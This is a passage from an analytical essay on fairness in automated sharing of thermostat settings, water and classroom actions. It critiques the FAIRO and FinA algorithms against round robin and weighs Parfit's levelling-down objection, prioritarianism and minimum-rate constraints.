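Equal turns can also mean very unequal amounts. In the water simulation by Zhao and colleagues, round robin met one household's full demand each time and split the remainder equally between the others. For example, when the three households that need 20, 40 and 120 litres a day share 90, the small one takes 20 litres on its own day and leaves 70 for the others, while the large one takes all 90 on its day. Households that want more get more from their turn, so after one turn each, the three have received 45, 75 and 150 litres.

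Recent simulations of energy use in buildings also show that equal treatment can have unequal effects. *OccuReward* (Zaregarizi and Yavari, 2026) built four occupant profiles from a database of real comfort votes. The young men were comfortable between 23.6 and 27.7 degrees Celsius, and the elderly women between 21.3 and 23.8. When the controller considered only energy, all the profiles shared the same indoor temperatures, but satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.85 for the young men and 0.12 for the elderly women. The elderly women's score rests on only 298 votes, so it is weak evidence about elderly women in general, but it does show how a single temperature can suit one group and not another.

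*Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) found a similar problem in simulated buildings that had to keep their combined electricity use under a cap. When one version of the controller sent every building the same cost signal, one building was too cold for 314 of the 719 time steps. Using less cooling would have saved power and made an overcooled building more comfortable, but it would have made a building that was already too warm less comfortable. Overall comfort improved when the controller learned to give more responsibility to the buildings that could save power and become more comfortable at the same time.

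### The case for equal treatment

The main argument for equal treatment is that designers need to know little about the occupants to apply it. Round robin needs no estimate of how warm anyone feels, whereas FaiR-IoT needs estimates of what each person is doing and how they respond to the temperature. If those estimates are wrong, its weights will be wrong too. Occupants would struggle to notice that error, but they can check a rota by looking at the clock.

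A rota is also hard to dispute. A tenant who wants more than a third of the turns has to give a reason, and the other two can usually find reasons of their own. *Equality as a decision heuristic* (1993) proposes that equal division is a useful benchmark for sharing. In experiments described in *Social Decision Heuristics, Role Schemas, and the Consumption of Shared Resources*, about 70 to 75 percent of participants asked for an equal share of a common resource. This agreement was fragile, since people whom the researchers had arbitrarily named "supervisor" tended to take more.

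A system can treat people equally in only some of its decisions. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that guarantees everyone a minimum share of the turns and gives the rest to whoever seems most skilled. With two people and a minimum of 25 percent, one turn in every four is reserved for each person, and the algorithm can assign the other two freely.

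They tested minimums of 25, 33 and 50 percent on 282 people who played a cooperative version of Tetris in pairs. Weaker players trusted the system more with a minimum of 33 percent than with 25, but full equality was not significantly better for trust than the 25 percent minimum. Team scores did not differ significantly between the three versions, so the researchers found no evidence that a fairer distribution made teams play worse. An online game is very different from a shared home, however, and the study asked for opinions only once, at the end. *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) has since found that people's judgements of a robot's fairness change during an interaction.

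The best practical example of equal turns comes from Alanya, on the Turkish coast. According to SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, growing numbers of fishermen crowded the best sites from 1960 onwards, which led to severe conflict. Over about 15 years they developed a system to end it. Each September they listed the fishing sites and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one site east every day until January, when the fish turned back and the boats began moving one site west each day. In 1983 there were 34 sites for 37 boats, so some fishermen drew blank lots and waited for a turn.

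Nobody had to measure how much each crew caught or how satisfied it was. The rules were not legally binding, but the community was small enough to monitor compliance itself, and it enforced the rules with social sanctions and occasionally threats of violence. SES Library reports that the fishermen saw the system as fair, citing the fact that some of them also used it for other species.

Equal turns worked well in Alanya partly because the fishermen all wanted a good site and only the boat at a site benefited from it, so it didn't help to have the same tastes as others. In a shared house, people want different temperatures, and an hour at 62 degrees benefits everyone who likes 62. A rota can therefore be a fair way to share fishing sites, but in a house where most people like 62, it can leave someone who prefers it warmer cold for most of the day.

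## What happens when a system equalises people's satisfaction over time?

A rota can satisfy some people more often than others. A system can correct this by recording how often its decisions suit each person and adjusting later decisions until those rates match. FAIRO, an algorithm published by Zhao and colleagues in 2023, works this way. In simulations it brought people's satisfaction rates very close together, but in the simulated house all three occupants would have been satisfied more often if they had taken turns.

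### Comparing people's records

FAIRO keeps two numbers for each person, u for unsatisfied steps and v for satisfied ones. At each step it adds 0.01 to v if the decision was close enough to what the person wanted, and to u otherwise. It then rescales the pair so that u² + v² = 1, which makes older steps gradually count for less.

We can picture each pair as an arrow of length 1. If every decision has suited someone, their arrow points straight along the v axis, and if none has, it points along the u axis. FAIRO compares two people by the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each person then gets a similarity score based on the cosines with everyone else:

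Lᵢ = (1/N) × Σ cos(cᵢ, cⱼ), summed over every other person j

Here N is the number of people and cᵢ is person i's arrow. Zhao and colleagues call the list of scores the fairness state, and the goal is for every score to be 1.

The formula as printed cannot reach that goal. It adds N − 1 cosines and divides by N, so its highest value is (N − 1)/N, or 0.67 for three people. Zhao and colleagues report scores of about 0.999, so their program must have calculated them differently, perhaps by dividing by N − 1.

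Suppose the program divides by N − 1 and the thermostat has been at 64.5 degrees for ten hours, while the sleeper wanted 62, the worker 67 and the relaxer 77. The sleeper and the worker have identical records, and the relaxer's is at right angles to both. The sleeper and the worker each score 0.5 and the relaxer scores 0, so the relaxer's record differs most from the others.

### Adjusting one person's influence

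In the house, FAIRO sets the thermostat to a weighted average of the temperatures people want. Learning the best weights for every situation would be difficult, so Zhao and colleagues split the problem up using the options framework, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. An option is a sub-policy that takes over in certain states and stops when a set condition holds. FAIRO has one option for each person, which runs for as long as that person has the lowest similarity score.

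A low score can mean that someone has done unusually badly or unusually well. FAIRO therefore also gives the option an input showing whether its person has the highest satisfaction in the group. The person's weight should probably fall if they do and rise if they don't.

The option makes this choice with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each available move. The three moves are to raise the person's weight, lower it or leave it alone. The option usually picks the move with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random. FAIRO then rescales all the weights to add up to 1, so raising one person's weight lowers everyone else's.

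This gradual adjustment can leave everyone dissatisfied for a while. With equal weights, the thermostat in the example starts at 68.7 degrees. The relaxer needs 74.5, which requires a weight of 0.8 if the other two share the rest equally. If each step adds 0.1 to the relaxer's weight before rescaling, getting there takes 13 steps, or 78 minutes at six minutes a step. For 11 of those steps, the setting is between 69.5 and 74.5, which suits nobody. Round robin skips this range by going straight to 77.

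FAIRO uses the weights differently in the other two simulations. In the water network, each household's weight is its share of the supply. In the virtual-reality classroom, FAIRO multiplies each learner's weight by an estimate of how that learner's preferred action would affect the other two learners, and chooses the action with the highest result.

### Why equal dissatisfaction gets a perfect score

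After each step, the option receives a reward:

reward = ζ × fairness + (1 − ζ) × performance

As in FaiR-IoT, the designer chooses ζ, and Zhao and colleagues set it to 0.5. The fairness part consists of the person's current similarity score and a bonus for improving it. The printed formula gives the bonus when similarity falls, which is probably a misprint, because it would train the option to do the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues describe. In the house, estimated thermal comfort makes up 80 percent of the performance part, and the person's satisfaction rate makes up the other 20 percent.

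The fairness part of FAIRO's reward compares people only with one another. If the thermostat stayed at 40 degrees all winter, all three arrows would point along the u axis, every cosine would be 1, and the fairness state would be perfect. Only the performance part penalises this, and with ζ at 0.5, the satisfaction rate accounts for about a tenth of the reward. A designer who set ζ to 1 to prioritise fairness would remove every incentive to satisfy anyone.

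### Results from the three simulations

Each simulation ran for 15,000 steps, which represented 62.5 days in the house and the water network. FAIRO took about 10,000 steps to settle, which would be nearly six weeks in a real household. The table below shows average satisfaction rates from steps 12,000 to 15,000. Under the median rule, the system chooses the action that ranks in the middle for its weighted effect on the other learners. The single network adjusts the weights without separate options.

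| Simulation and rule | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House: FAIRO | 0.642 | 0.649 | 0.641 | 0.644 |
| House: round robin | 0.748 | 0.785 | 0.698 | 0.744 |
| House: averaging | 0.452 | 0.506 | 0.487 | 0.482 |
| Water: FAIRO | 0.540 | 0.540 | 0.535 | 0.538 |
| Water: round robin | 0.496 | 0.462 | 0.596 | 0.518 |
| Water: shares in proportion to demand | 0.267 | 0.249 | 0.244 | 0.253 |
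| Classroom: FAIRO | 0.639 | 0.647 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Classroom: median rule | 0.761 | 0.821 | 0.554 | 0.712 |
| Classroom: round robin | 0.594 | 0.671 | 0.583 | 0.616 |
| Classroom: single network | 0.708 | 0.811 | 0.638 | 0.719 |

In the house, FAIRO satisfied every occupant more often than averaging did, but less often than round robin. Compared with round robin, the three occupants were satisfied in about 11, 14 and 6 fewer steps per hundred. This is levelling down, because it made people worse off without making anyone better off. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the loss and attribute it to fairness being one of FAIRO's objectives. They add that round robin gives one room exactly its preferred setting at every step.

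The inequality that FAIRO removed was also small, since Jain's index for the three round-robin rates was already 0.998. Even someone who cared only about the least satisfied occupant would choose round robin, because that occupant's rate was 0.698 under round robin and 0.641 under FAIRO.

FAIRO looks better if we judge the house by thermal comfort. Zhao and colleagues report the mean and variance of the predicted mean vote in each room, the comfort scale FaiR-IoT used, where 0 is neutral. Adding the square of the mean to the variance gives the average squared distance from neutral, so lower is better. FAIRO scored better than round robin for all three occupants (0.61, 0.61 and 0.68 against 0.72, 0.70 and 0.73), but plain averaging scored better still (0.57, 0.50 and 0.57). The two measures probably differ because the satisfaction rate depends on the thermostat setting, not the room temperature.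 FAIRO therefore levelled down the satisfaction rate it was trying to equalise, but it might not have made real occupants less comfortable.

In the water network, compared with round robin, FAIRO raised satisfaction for the two least satisfied households and on average, but lowered it for the third. Sharing water in proportion to demand produced satisfaction rates almost as even as FAIRO's, but less than half as high. If we ignore stored water, proportional sharing satisfies either all three households or none, because each gets the same fraction of its demand. With a supply of 1.5 times the largest demand, all three could reach the 80 percent threshold only when the two smaller demands together came to no more than 87.5 percent of the largest. At other times, the system could have satisfied at least one household by sharing less evenly.

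The classroom result depends on which method FAIRO is compared with. Compared with the median rule, FAIRO raised the least satisfied learner from 0.554 to 0.638 but lowered the others from 0.761 to 0.639 and from 0.821 to 0.647. Together, the other two lost about 3.5 times as much as the least satisfied learner gained. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much extra weight the worst-off person should get, which welfare functions are meant to specify.

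The single network gave the third learner the same rate as FAIRO, 0.638, and gave the other two much higher rates. On these averages, FAIRO levelled down in the classroom as well. However, the single network's results varied much more over time, so a learner could have had longer bad spells with it. The version of the study that Zhao and colleagues presented at the 2024 ICCPS conference leaves this network out of the comparison.

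### What does the 35 percent improvement measure?

Zhao and colleagues report that FAIRO improves fairness by an average of 35.36 percent across the house (43.35 percent), the water network (26.38 percent) and the classroom (36.35 percent). This does not mean that people were 35 percent more satisfied or that the gaps between them shrank by 35 percent.

The calculation starts by finding the person with the highest similarity score at each step. In the house under FAIRO, the three occupants had the highest score 34, 29.4 and 36.6 percent of the time. These figures differ by an average of 4.8 percentage points, and Zhao and colleagues count a smaller average difference as fairer. They call this measure "equal opportunity", after a test for classifiers that requires a model to recognise positive cases equally often in every group.

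With three people, the person whose record is most similar to the others' is always the one whose satisfaction is in the middle. The headline figure therefore measures how evenly people take turns being the second most satisfied. It would not change if everyone's satisfaction were halved, or if the gap between the most and least satisfied widened, as long as people kept the same order.

The improvements also appear to be in percentage points. In the classroom, the average difference under FAIRO was 12.1 points, and the reported improvement over the median rule was 54.6. These add up to 66.7, exactly the average difference when one person is always in the middle. In relative terms, the improvement would be 82 percent. The headline figure therefore probably understates how much FAIRO changed this measure, but we can learn little from that measure about how well the system treated anyone.

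The 2024 conference version repeats the 35.36 percent figure but gives the house figure as 49.2 percent, because it compares FAIRO with one fewer method. The three figures it reports average 37.3 percent. Removing the same method from all three simulations would raise that average to 38.6 percent.

Both versions also give inconsistent figures for the classroom. They use the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare how people's satisfaction was distributed over time, with 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The text gives FAIRO's average divergence as 0.021 and the table gives 0.094, but the three pairs of learners listed in the table average 0.014. The next lowest method scored 0.427, so FAIRO has the lowest divergence whichever figure is right.

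### The levelling-down objection

In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit set out the best-known argument for thinking there was nothing good about what FAIRO did to satisfaction in the house. He was considering cases in which nobody deserves more than anyone else or has a special claim, which fits three occupants who share a thermostat on equal terms.

Parfit directed his Levelling Down Objection at people he called telic egalitarians, who believe that inequality is bad in itself, apart from any harm it causes. If they are right, removing inequality must be good in at least one way, however it is done. Suppose some people can see and others are blind. Blinding everyone who can see would remove the inequality without helping the people who were already blind. Telic egalitarians have to accept that this would be an improvement in one respect, which many people find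 absurd.

Telic egalitarians do not have to recommend blinding anyone. Nearly all of them value things other than equality, such as people's welfare, and can say that the harm far outweighs the gain in equality. The objection is that the increase in equality is not good in any way. In the house, replacing round robin with FAIRO reduced the gap between the most and least satisfied occupants from 0.087 to 0.008. A telic egalitarian who judges people's situations by their satisfaction rates must count the smaller gap in FAIRO's favour, even if they prefer round robin overall. Someone who accepts the objection would give it no weight.

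### How egalitarians reply

One reply is that the overall verdict matters most. Parfit described moderate egalitarians, who think that a more unequal outcome is better on balance whenever it is worse for nobody. They would prefer half the population at 100 and half at 200 to everyone at 100. They could still reject an outcome with half at 70 and half at 200, although its total is higher than with everyone at 100, because half the population would be made worse off so that the other half could gain. Moderates would choose round robin for the house.

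Parfit (2012) later argued that this does not answer the objection, because a moral theory can give the right verdict and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse. He was right that the philosophical disagreement remains, but it matters less to a designer who only has to choose a rule, because moderates and their critics would choose the same one here.

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin thinks a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is, because it is unfair for some to be worse off through no fault or choice of their own. Others find this conclusion absurd. Temkin does not think we should blind anybody, because "Equality is not all that matters."

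Temkin argues that the objection gets most of its force from a principle he calls the Slogan, which is that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for somebody in some respect. In his counterexample, the worst sinners have a better afterlife than the saints. Improving the sinners' afterlife need not harm the saints, who may not know about it, but many people would still think the result unjust. If they are right, an outcome can be worse in some respect without being worse for anyone, and inequality could make an outcome worse in the same way.

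The economist and philosopher John Broome replied that the injustice is bad for the saints, since they deserve to do better than the sinners. Temkin then changed the example to include only sinners, who enjoy an afterlife fit for saints. This still seemed unjust to him, but it could hardly be bad for the sinners. Broome saw no injustice in that case, because he thought what people deserve depends on how others are doing.

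Temkin's examples make it hard to treat the Slogan as obviously true, but rejecting it does not show that inequality is bad in itself. Someone could think undeserved rewards are bad even when they harm nobody, and still see nothing good in blinding people for the sake of equality. Parfit also thought the Slogan, which he called the Person-affecting Claim, was weaker than the objection it was meant to support. He concluded that the objection had great force but was not decisive.

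In the house, a follower of Temkin could point to the third occupant, who had the least regular routine and the lowest satisfaction rate under round robin. An irregular routine may be nobody's fault, for example if a job requires night shifts, and it seems unfair for someone to be comfortable less often because of it. That is a good reason to look for a rule that helps the third occupant, but FAIRO lowered that person's rate too.

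### Objecting to inequality without levelling down

Egalitarians can also avoid the objection by adopting what Parfit calls deontic egalitarianism, the view that we should sometimes aim for equality because justice requires it, not because inequality makes an outcome worse. Deontic egalitarians can say that worse-off people have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim to have others brought down to theirs.

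The drawback is that deontic egalitarians may have no grounds to object to inequality that nobody caused. Parfit imagined two populations separated by an ocean and unaware of each other, one much better off than the other. On the deontic view, this involves no injustice. This drawback matters less for a shared thermostat, because the designer chose the rule that produced the unequal results and could have chosen another.

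Parfit's other alternative was the Priority View, which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He compared worse-off people to people at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. On this view, a cold person's need for warmth is urgent because they are cold, whether or not their housemates are comfortable, and making the housemates cold as well would do no good at all.

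When the Priority View is applied to satisfaction rates, round robin is preferable in the house, however much priority the worst-off person gets. In the water network, FAIRO is preferable to round robin, again with any amount of priority, because it produced a higher minimum, a higher total for the two least satisfied households and a higher total for all three. In the classroom, the choice between FAIRO and the median rule depends on how much priority the third learner should have, but the single network is better than FAIRO on any version of the view.

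Temkin objects that the Priority View is not about equality. Under that view, any gain for the person who is already best off is an improvement, provided that nobody else loses. An example would be a new control program that raised the second occupant's rate from 0.785 to 0.95 and left the other two unchanged. People who would be uneasy about this are probably responding to the gap itself, or to how they expect it to affect the household.

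Inequality can cause envy and conflict, or give some people power over others. Parfit distinguished these effects from the badness of inequality itself, and a utilitarian can object to them as strongly as an egalitarian. Preventing them may be the best defence of using FAIRO in the house. If the third occupant resented being satisfied less often than the others, a thermostat that satisfied everyone more equally could prevent arguments, and all three might think that worth a few less comfortable hours. But the change would then benefit people, so it would not be levelling down once we counted everything that mattered to them.

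The simulation provides no evidence that this would happen. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully consider how people's relationships with each other may affect how satisfied they feel. Under round robin, the gap between the most and least satisfied occupants was about nine steps in a hundred, which they might not have noticed.

### Setting a minimum instead of closing the gap

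Levelling down is common in other areas of machine learning. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates it with an imaginary cancer-screening system that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its designers can catch more of the missed cancers by treating more borderline Black patients as high risk, though this also leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point, going further would cause too many errors. The designers could still close the remaining gap by treating some borderline white patients as low risk, but the system would then miss more cancers among white patients without finding any more among Black patients.

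Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why software tends to take that last step. Requiring two groups to have equal rates does not determine what the rate should be, so the software selects the equal rate that loses the least accuracy. This usually means changing the least certain predictions in both groups, up in one and down in the other. FAIRO's fairness state does not specify a rate either, since any satisfaction rate is acceptable as long as everyone has it.

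They ran sample code from two widely used fairness toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and in both the gap closed partly because results for the better-off group got worse. They also cite a 2022 study by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues, which found that most fairness methods for computer vision narrowed the gap while lowering the average detection rate for every group. Developers often report only the size of the gap, which hides such losses. The 35.36 percent figure for FAIRO hides them too, although Zhao and colleagues also published the individual satisfaction rates that reveal them.

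The comparison with screening is limited because Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that do nothing for the worse-off group, while in a shared system one person often has to lose for another to gain. The two learners who were most satisfied under the median rule have a weaker complaint against FAIRO than the occupants of the house do, because the third learner did better under FAIRO.

As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints. The designer sets the lowest acceptable rate for any group, then looks for the best overall performance that keeps every group at or above it. A group already above the minimum does not have to come down to match the others.

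A designer could apply the same idea to the satisfaction rates in the table by requiring at least 0.5 for each person and then choosing the rule with the highest average. This selects round robin in the house, FAIRO in the water network and the single network in the classroom. Among the rules in the table, it avoids levelling down in all three cases, because a rule that is worse for some people and better for nobody always has a lower average.

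The minimum is hard to choose. If it rises to 0.6, the choices for the house and the classroom stay the same, but no rule for the water network qualifies, and the designer needs another way to decide who gets too little water. If it falls to 0.45, round robin qualifies in the water network, and FAIRO is chosen only because its average is slightly higher. A minimum also ignores inequality above it, so an occupant whose satisfaction is 0.51 would have no complaint against a housemate at 0.95. Some egalitarians would find that hard to accept, but the occupant could at least ask for a higher minimum, which would not require making the housemate colder.

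## Should a system share out harm instead of satisfaction?

With a tolerance of 2.5 degrees, a satisfaction rate counts a thermostat setting 3 degrees from what someone wants as a miss, the same as one 13 degrees away. FinA (Fairness in Adverse Effects), which Zhao and Elmalaki introduced in 2023, measures harm by how far each decision misses and is designed to spread it evenly. It spread harm very evenly in a simulated house, but taking turns satisfied people more often.

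### What counts as harm?

FinA defines harm as the distance between what the system does and what a person wanted. For a thermostat,

vₙ = |setting − person n's preferred temperature|

At 69.5 degrees, the sleeper who wants 62, the worker who wants 67 and the relaxer who wants 77 suffer harms of 7.5, 2.5 and 7.5. (If someone has several preferred settings, the printed formula uses the distance to the farthest one. This is probably a mistake, because a person equally happy at 62 and 67 would count as harmed at both. In the experiment, each activity had only one preferred temperature.)

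Zhao and Elmalaki justify counting harm by citing loss aversion, the finding that a loss can feel about twice as powerful as an equal gain. This is a weak reason for their definition. People feel losses relative to a reference point, which in FinA is each person's ideal. Nobody can do better than their ideal, so there are no gains to compare with the losses, and doubling every loss would not change which setting is best.

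*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a lower reference point, a default level of wellbeing. It counts harm only below that level, and only to the extent that a different action would have left the person better off. In the paper's example, a diner owes a customary tip of 20 dollars but has only 5. She harms the waiter if she leaves 1 dollar, but not if she leaves all 5.

The two definitions can give different amounts of harm. Suppose a household needs 120 litres of water, the default is 80 percent of need, or 96 litres, and the whole supply is 90 litres. If the household gets 60 litres, its harm is 60 when measured as the distance from what it wanted. By the other definition its harm is 30, because no division could have given it more than 90.

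However, somebody has to choose the default, and that choice can change which option counts as more harmful. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can either stay on a medicine that keeps them stable or have an operation that will probably cure them but might kill them. If the default is full health, the operation has the lower expected harm as long as the risk of death is below one half. If the default is the stable condition the patient is used to, the medicine does no harm. FinA avoids this choice by treating every departure from the ideal as harm.

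### Five ways to share it

FinA has five formulations, and four of them use a record of past harm. Each person's past burden is an average over the last 100 steps, weighted towards recent ones:

uₙ = (1/100) × Σ (j/100) × vₙⱼ

Here j runs from 0 for the oldest step to 99 for the latest. The weights average 0.495, so someone who has been 10 degrees from their preference throughout has a burden of 4.95.

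| Formulation | What the system minimises |
|---|---|
| 1. Equal harm now | (spread of v around its average) + λ × (average v) |
| 2. Cap | B, where vₙ + uₙ is no more than B for anyone |
| 3. Mixed | α × (equal harm now) + β × Σ uₙvₙ |
| 4. Index | y = 1 + CV² of the totals uₙ + vₙ |
| 5. Index and cap | α × y + β × B |

"Equal harm now" does not take the past into account. Without the λ (lambda) term, the system could equalise harm by harming everyone more. If λ is close to zero, the system sets the temperature to 70.75 degrees, which is 8.75, 3.75 and 6.25 degrees from what the three occupants want.

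The cap limits each person's current harm to B minus their past burden, so it is tightest for whoever has suffered most recently. The system looks for the smallest B that keeps everyone within their cap. This prevents levelling down within a single decision, because a setting closer to what everyone wanted would allow a smaller B.

The mixed formulation adds a term in which each degree of harm counts in proportion to the person's past burden. (Zhao and Elmalaki write this term with a separate harm budget for each person, but minimising the budgets brings them down to the harm itself.)

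The index formulation minimises the reciprocal of a fairness index like Jain's, and also limits how far anyone's total can be from the average. It has no term for how much harm people suffer, so it can make absurd choices. Suppose three people with no past burdens want 62, 67 and 72, and the system can choose any setting from 60 to 80. The index is highest at 80, where the distances from what people want are 18, 13 and 8, because these are proportionally closer to one another than at any sensible setting. Zhao and Elmalaki report that this formulation kept accumulated harm within a lower range than the others, so either past burdens or some detail of their program must have prevented such choices.

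Adding the cap to the index solves this problem. With three people, y is always between 1 and 3, whereas B is in degrees and can vary much more. If α and β are equal, as in the experiment, the cap therefore has most of the influence.

### One decision under the cap

Suppose the thermostat has been at 64.5 for ten hours (100 steps of six minutes), while the three occupants wanted 62, 67 and 77. The sleeper and the worker have each been 2.5 degrees from their preference and each have a burden of 1.2. The relaxer has been 12.5 degrees away and has a burden of 6.2.

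| Person | Past burden | Harm at 69.5 | Total | Harm at 72 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper (62) | 1.2 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 10 | 11.2 |
| Worker (67) | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 5 | 6.2 |
| Relaxer (77) | 6.2 | 7.5 | 13.7 | 5 | 11.2 |

Without the past burdens, the cap would set the house to 69.5, halfway between the two extreme wishes. With them, the relaxer's total at 69.5 is the largest, at 13.7, and the system can reduce it by making the house warmer. It stops at about 72, where the sleeper's total has risen to match the relaxer's. This is 2.5 degrees closer to the relaxer's wish, half the difference between their past burdens.

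At 72, the relaxer is still 5 degrees too cold, and with the cap the setting could never rise enough to satisfy them. The four preferred temperatures in the experiment ran from 62 to 77, so one person's harm could exceed another's by at most 15 degrees at any step, and their burdens could differ by at most 7.4. The setting could therefore move at most 3.7 degrees, from 69.5 to 73.2, but the relaxer needs at least 74.5 to be within the tolerance. Whenever one person is asleep and another is relaxing, the cap leaves both dissatisfied. If their wishes stay the same, the setting drifts back to 69.5.

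The cap also doesn't depend on how many people want each setting. If ten people with equal burdens want 62 and one wants 77, the setting is still 69.5. People can also gain by exaggerating. A relaxer who asks for 80 instead of 77 raises the setting by 1.5 degrees, compared with 1 degree under averaging in a house of three, and builds up a larger recorded burden for later.

Beckers and colleagues suggest a looser rule for groups, including groups of one. The system adds up everyone's harm and applies a penalty only if a group's average harm exceeds the overall average by a set margin. If we measure harm by distance and use a margin of 3 degrees and a large penalty, the three occupants get 68.5 degrees. The relaxer is then 8.5 degrees from their preference, but the average distance is 5.5, slightly less than the 5.8 at 69.5.

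### What happened in the simulation

Zhao and Elmalaki simulated three occupants for 3,000 steps, or about 12 days. One had a regular weekly routine, another had an unpredictable routine, and the third was in between. At every step, an optimisation program used each person's known preferences to calculate a new setting. FinA did not learn during the simulation. According to *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026), earlier systems that combined people's preferences and physiological measurements to set a shared temperature also used predefined rules. The paper's own system trains a separate comfort model for each person and gives the predictions to a reinforcement-learning program.

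The table shows the average coefficient of variation for accumulated harm and for satisfaction rates, both over a moving window of 100 steps.

| Rule | Variation in harm | Variation in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Equal harm now | 0.026 | 0.057 |
| Cap | 0.004 | 0.066 |
| Mixed | 0.038 | 0.365 |
| Index | 0.027 | 0.624 |
| Index and cap | 0.004 | 0.077 |
| Averaging | 0.157 | 0.370 |
| Round robin | 0.160 | 0.124 |

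The 0.624 is probably a misprint. Zhao and Elmalaki also give an average fairness index of 0.929 for the same satisfaction rates, which is only possible if the average variation is about 0.28 or less.

All five formulations spread harm much more evenly than averaging or round robin did. This shows that the calculations work, but the test is not demanding, because FinA was designed to even out harm and the other two rules were not.

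Round robin had the highest overall satisfaction rate, but Zhao and Elmalaki describe its satisfaction rates as unfair because the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them was 0.723, the highest of any rule. That measure depends on how much the rates overlap, so it can be high even when the gaps are small. For example, rates that always stayed close to 0.40, 0.44 and 0.48 would barely overlap. Round robin's satisfaction rates appear more even than averaging's when compared by coefficient of variation. However, round robin exposed people to settings more than 10 degrees from their preference in a notable number of steps, which satisfaction rates don't measure.

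### Is FinA 66.7 percent fairer than FaiR-IoT?

Zhao and Elmalaki report that FinA improved people's perception of fairness by an average of 66.7 percent compared with FaiR-IoT, Elmalaki's 2021 controller. The occupants were simulated, so the study did not measure anyone's perception. The figure comes from comparing two coefficients of variation, about 0.20 for FinA and 0.6 for FaiR-IoT.

FinA's coefficient measures the spread of accumulated harm, while Elmalaki's measures the spread of the weights that FaiR-IoT gave to each person's wish. Both papers call the quantity "utility" and use the same recency-weighted formula, so it is easy to miss that the coefficients aren't comparable. Plain averaging scores a perfect 0 on FaiR-IoT's measure but 0.157 on FinA's.

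The 0.20 also looks wrong. The table's five harm figures average 0.02, so somebody may have misplaced a decimal point. With 0.02, the same calculation would give an improvement of about 97 percent, but that would be no more meaningful. A fair comparison would run FaiR-IoT in the same house and measure the harm caused by its settings.

### Distance or a threshold?

Distance and satisfaction can rank the same policies in opposite orders. In the table below, the sleeper, the worker and the relaxer want 62, 67 and 77 for 30 hours.

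| Policy | Comfortable hours | Average distance | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69.5 throughout | 0, 30, 0 | 7.5, 2.5, 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Round robin | 10, 10, 10 | 6.7, 5.0, 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Half at 64.5, half at 77 | 15, 15, 15 | 8.8, 6.3, 6.3 | 7.1 |

Splitting the time between 64.5 and 77 is best and 69.5 is worst if we judge by the comfortable hours of the person who has the fewest. The order reverses if we judge by the distance of the person who is farthest from their preference.

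The reason is that a measure based on distance always favours compromise. If a person's preference stays the same, a series of different settings can never bring them closer on average than holding the mean of those settings. The mean of the round-robin settings is 68.7. Holding it would leave the sleeper and the relaxer at the same average distance from their preferences as round robin does, and would bring the worker more than 3 degrees closer. A threshold counts only whether a setting is close enough to a person's preference, so it favours taking turns when people want very different things.

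Engineers who assess buildings face the same choice. *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* (2024) criticises one common count of uncomfortable hours for penalising small and large deviations alike. Carlucci, Pagliano and Sangalli, in *Statistical analysis of the ranking capability of long-term thermal discomfort indices*, applied 16 measures of discomfort to 54 versions of a simulated office building in Rome and found that the measures favoured quite different designs. They preferred averaging the predicted percentage of dissatisfied people to counting hours outside a comfort range, because the average reflects how severe the discomfort is.

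Evidence from real occupants is less favourable to that preference. *Improved long-term thermal comfort indices for continuous monitoring* compared temperature measurements with satisfaction surveys in four air-conditioned offices in Sydney. Measures based on the predicted percentage of dissatisfied people correlated only weakly with satisfaction. The best measure from existing standards was the percentage of time outside a temperature range (r = −0.63), which supports using a threshold. A new measure, the percentage of time when the daily temperature range exceeded a threshold, correlated more strongly (r = −0.8). This suggests that round robin could reduce satisfaction, because it can produce large swings in temperature.

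*Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes* (2012) combines the two approaches by counting only the degrees beyond a tolerance. This stops a system from inconveniencing one person to bring another from 2 degrees away from their preferred temperature to 1. But the measure still favours compromise over taking turns. With a tolerance of 2.5 degrees, the group average is 3.3 degrees beyond the tolerance at a compromise temperature of 69.5, and 5 degrees beyond it when people take turns.

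Distance is the better measure when a near miss is much better than a wide one. Half the water a household needs is far more useful than none, but a satisfaction rate would count both as unsatisfied. For the thermostat, a threshold seems better if the sleeper cannot sleep at 69.5 degrees, because a permanent compromise would mean never sleeping well. If very cold settings are dangerous for someone, a threshold is not enough, and the designer should also rule those settings out.

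### Why less harm can look less fair

The coefficient of variation can rank two systems differently for satisfaction and dissatisfaction, even when the two are exact opposites. Suppose one system satisfies two people 90 and 80 percent of the time, and another satisfies them 50 and 40 percent of the time. The first system is more even in satisfaction (0.06 against 0.11). Dissatisfaction is 10 and 20 percent in the first system and 50 and 60 percent in the second, so the second is more even in dissatisfaction (0.09 against 0.33). The gap between the two people is always 10 points, but the coefficient measures that gap relative to the average, which is different each time.

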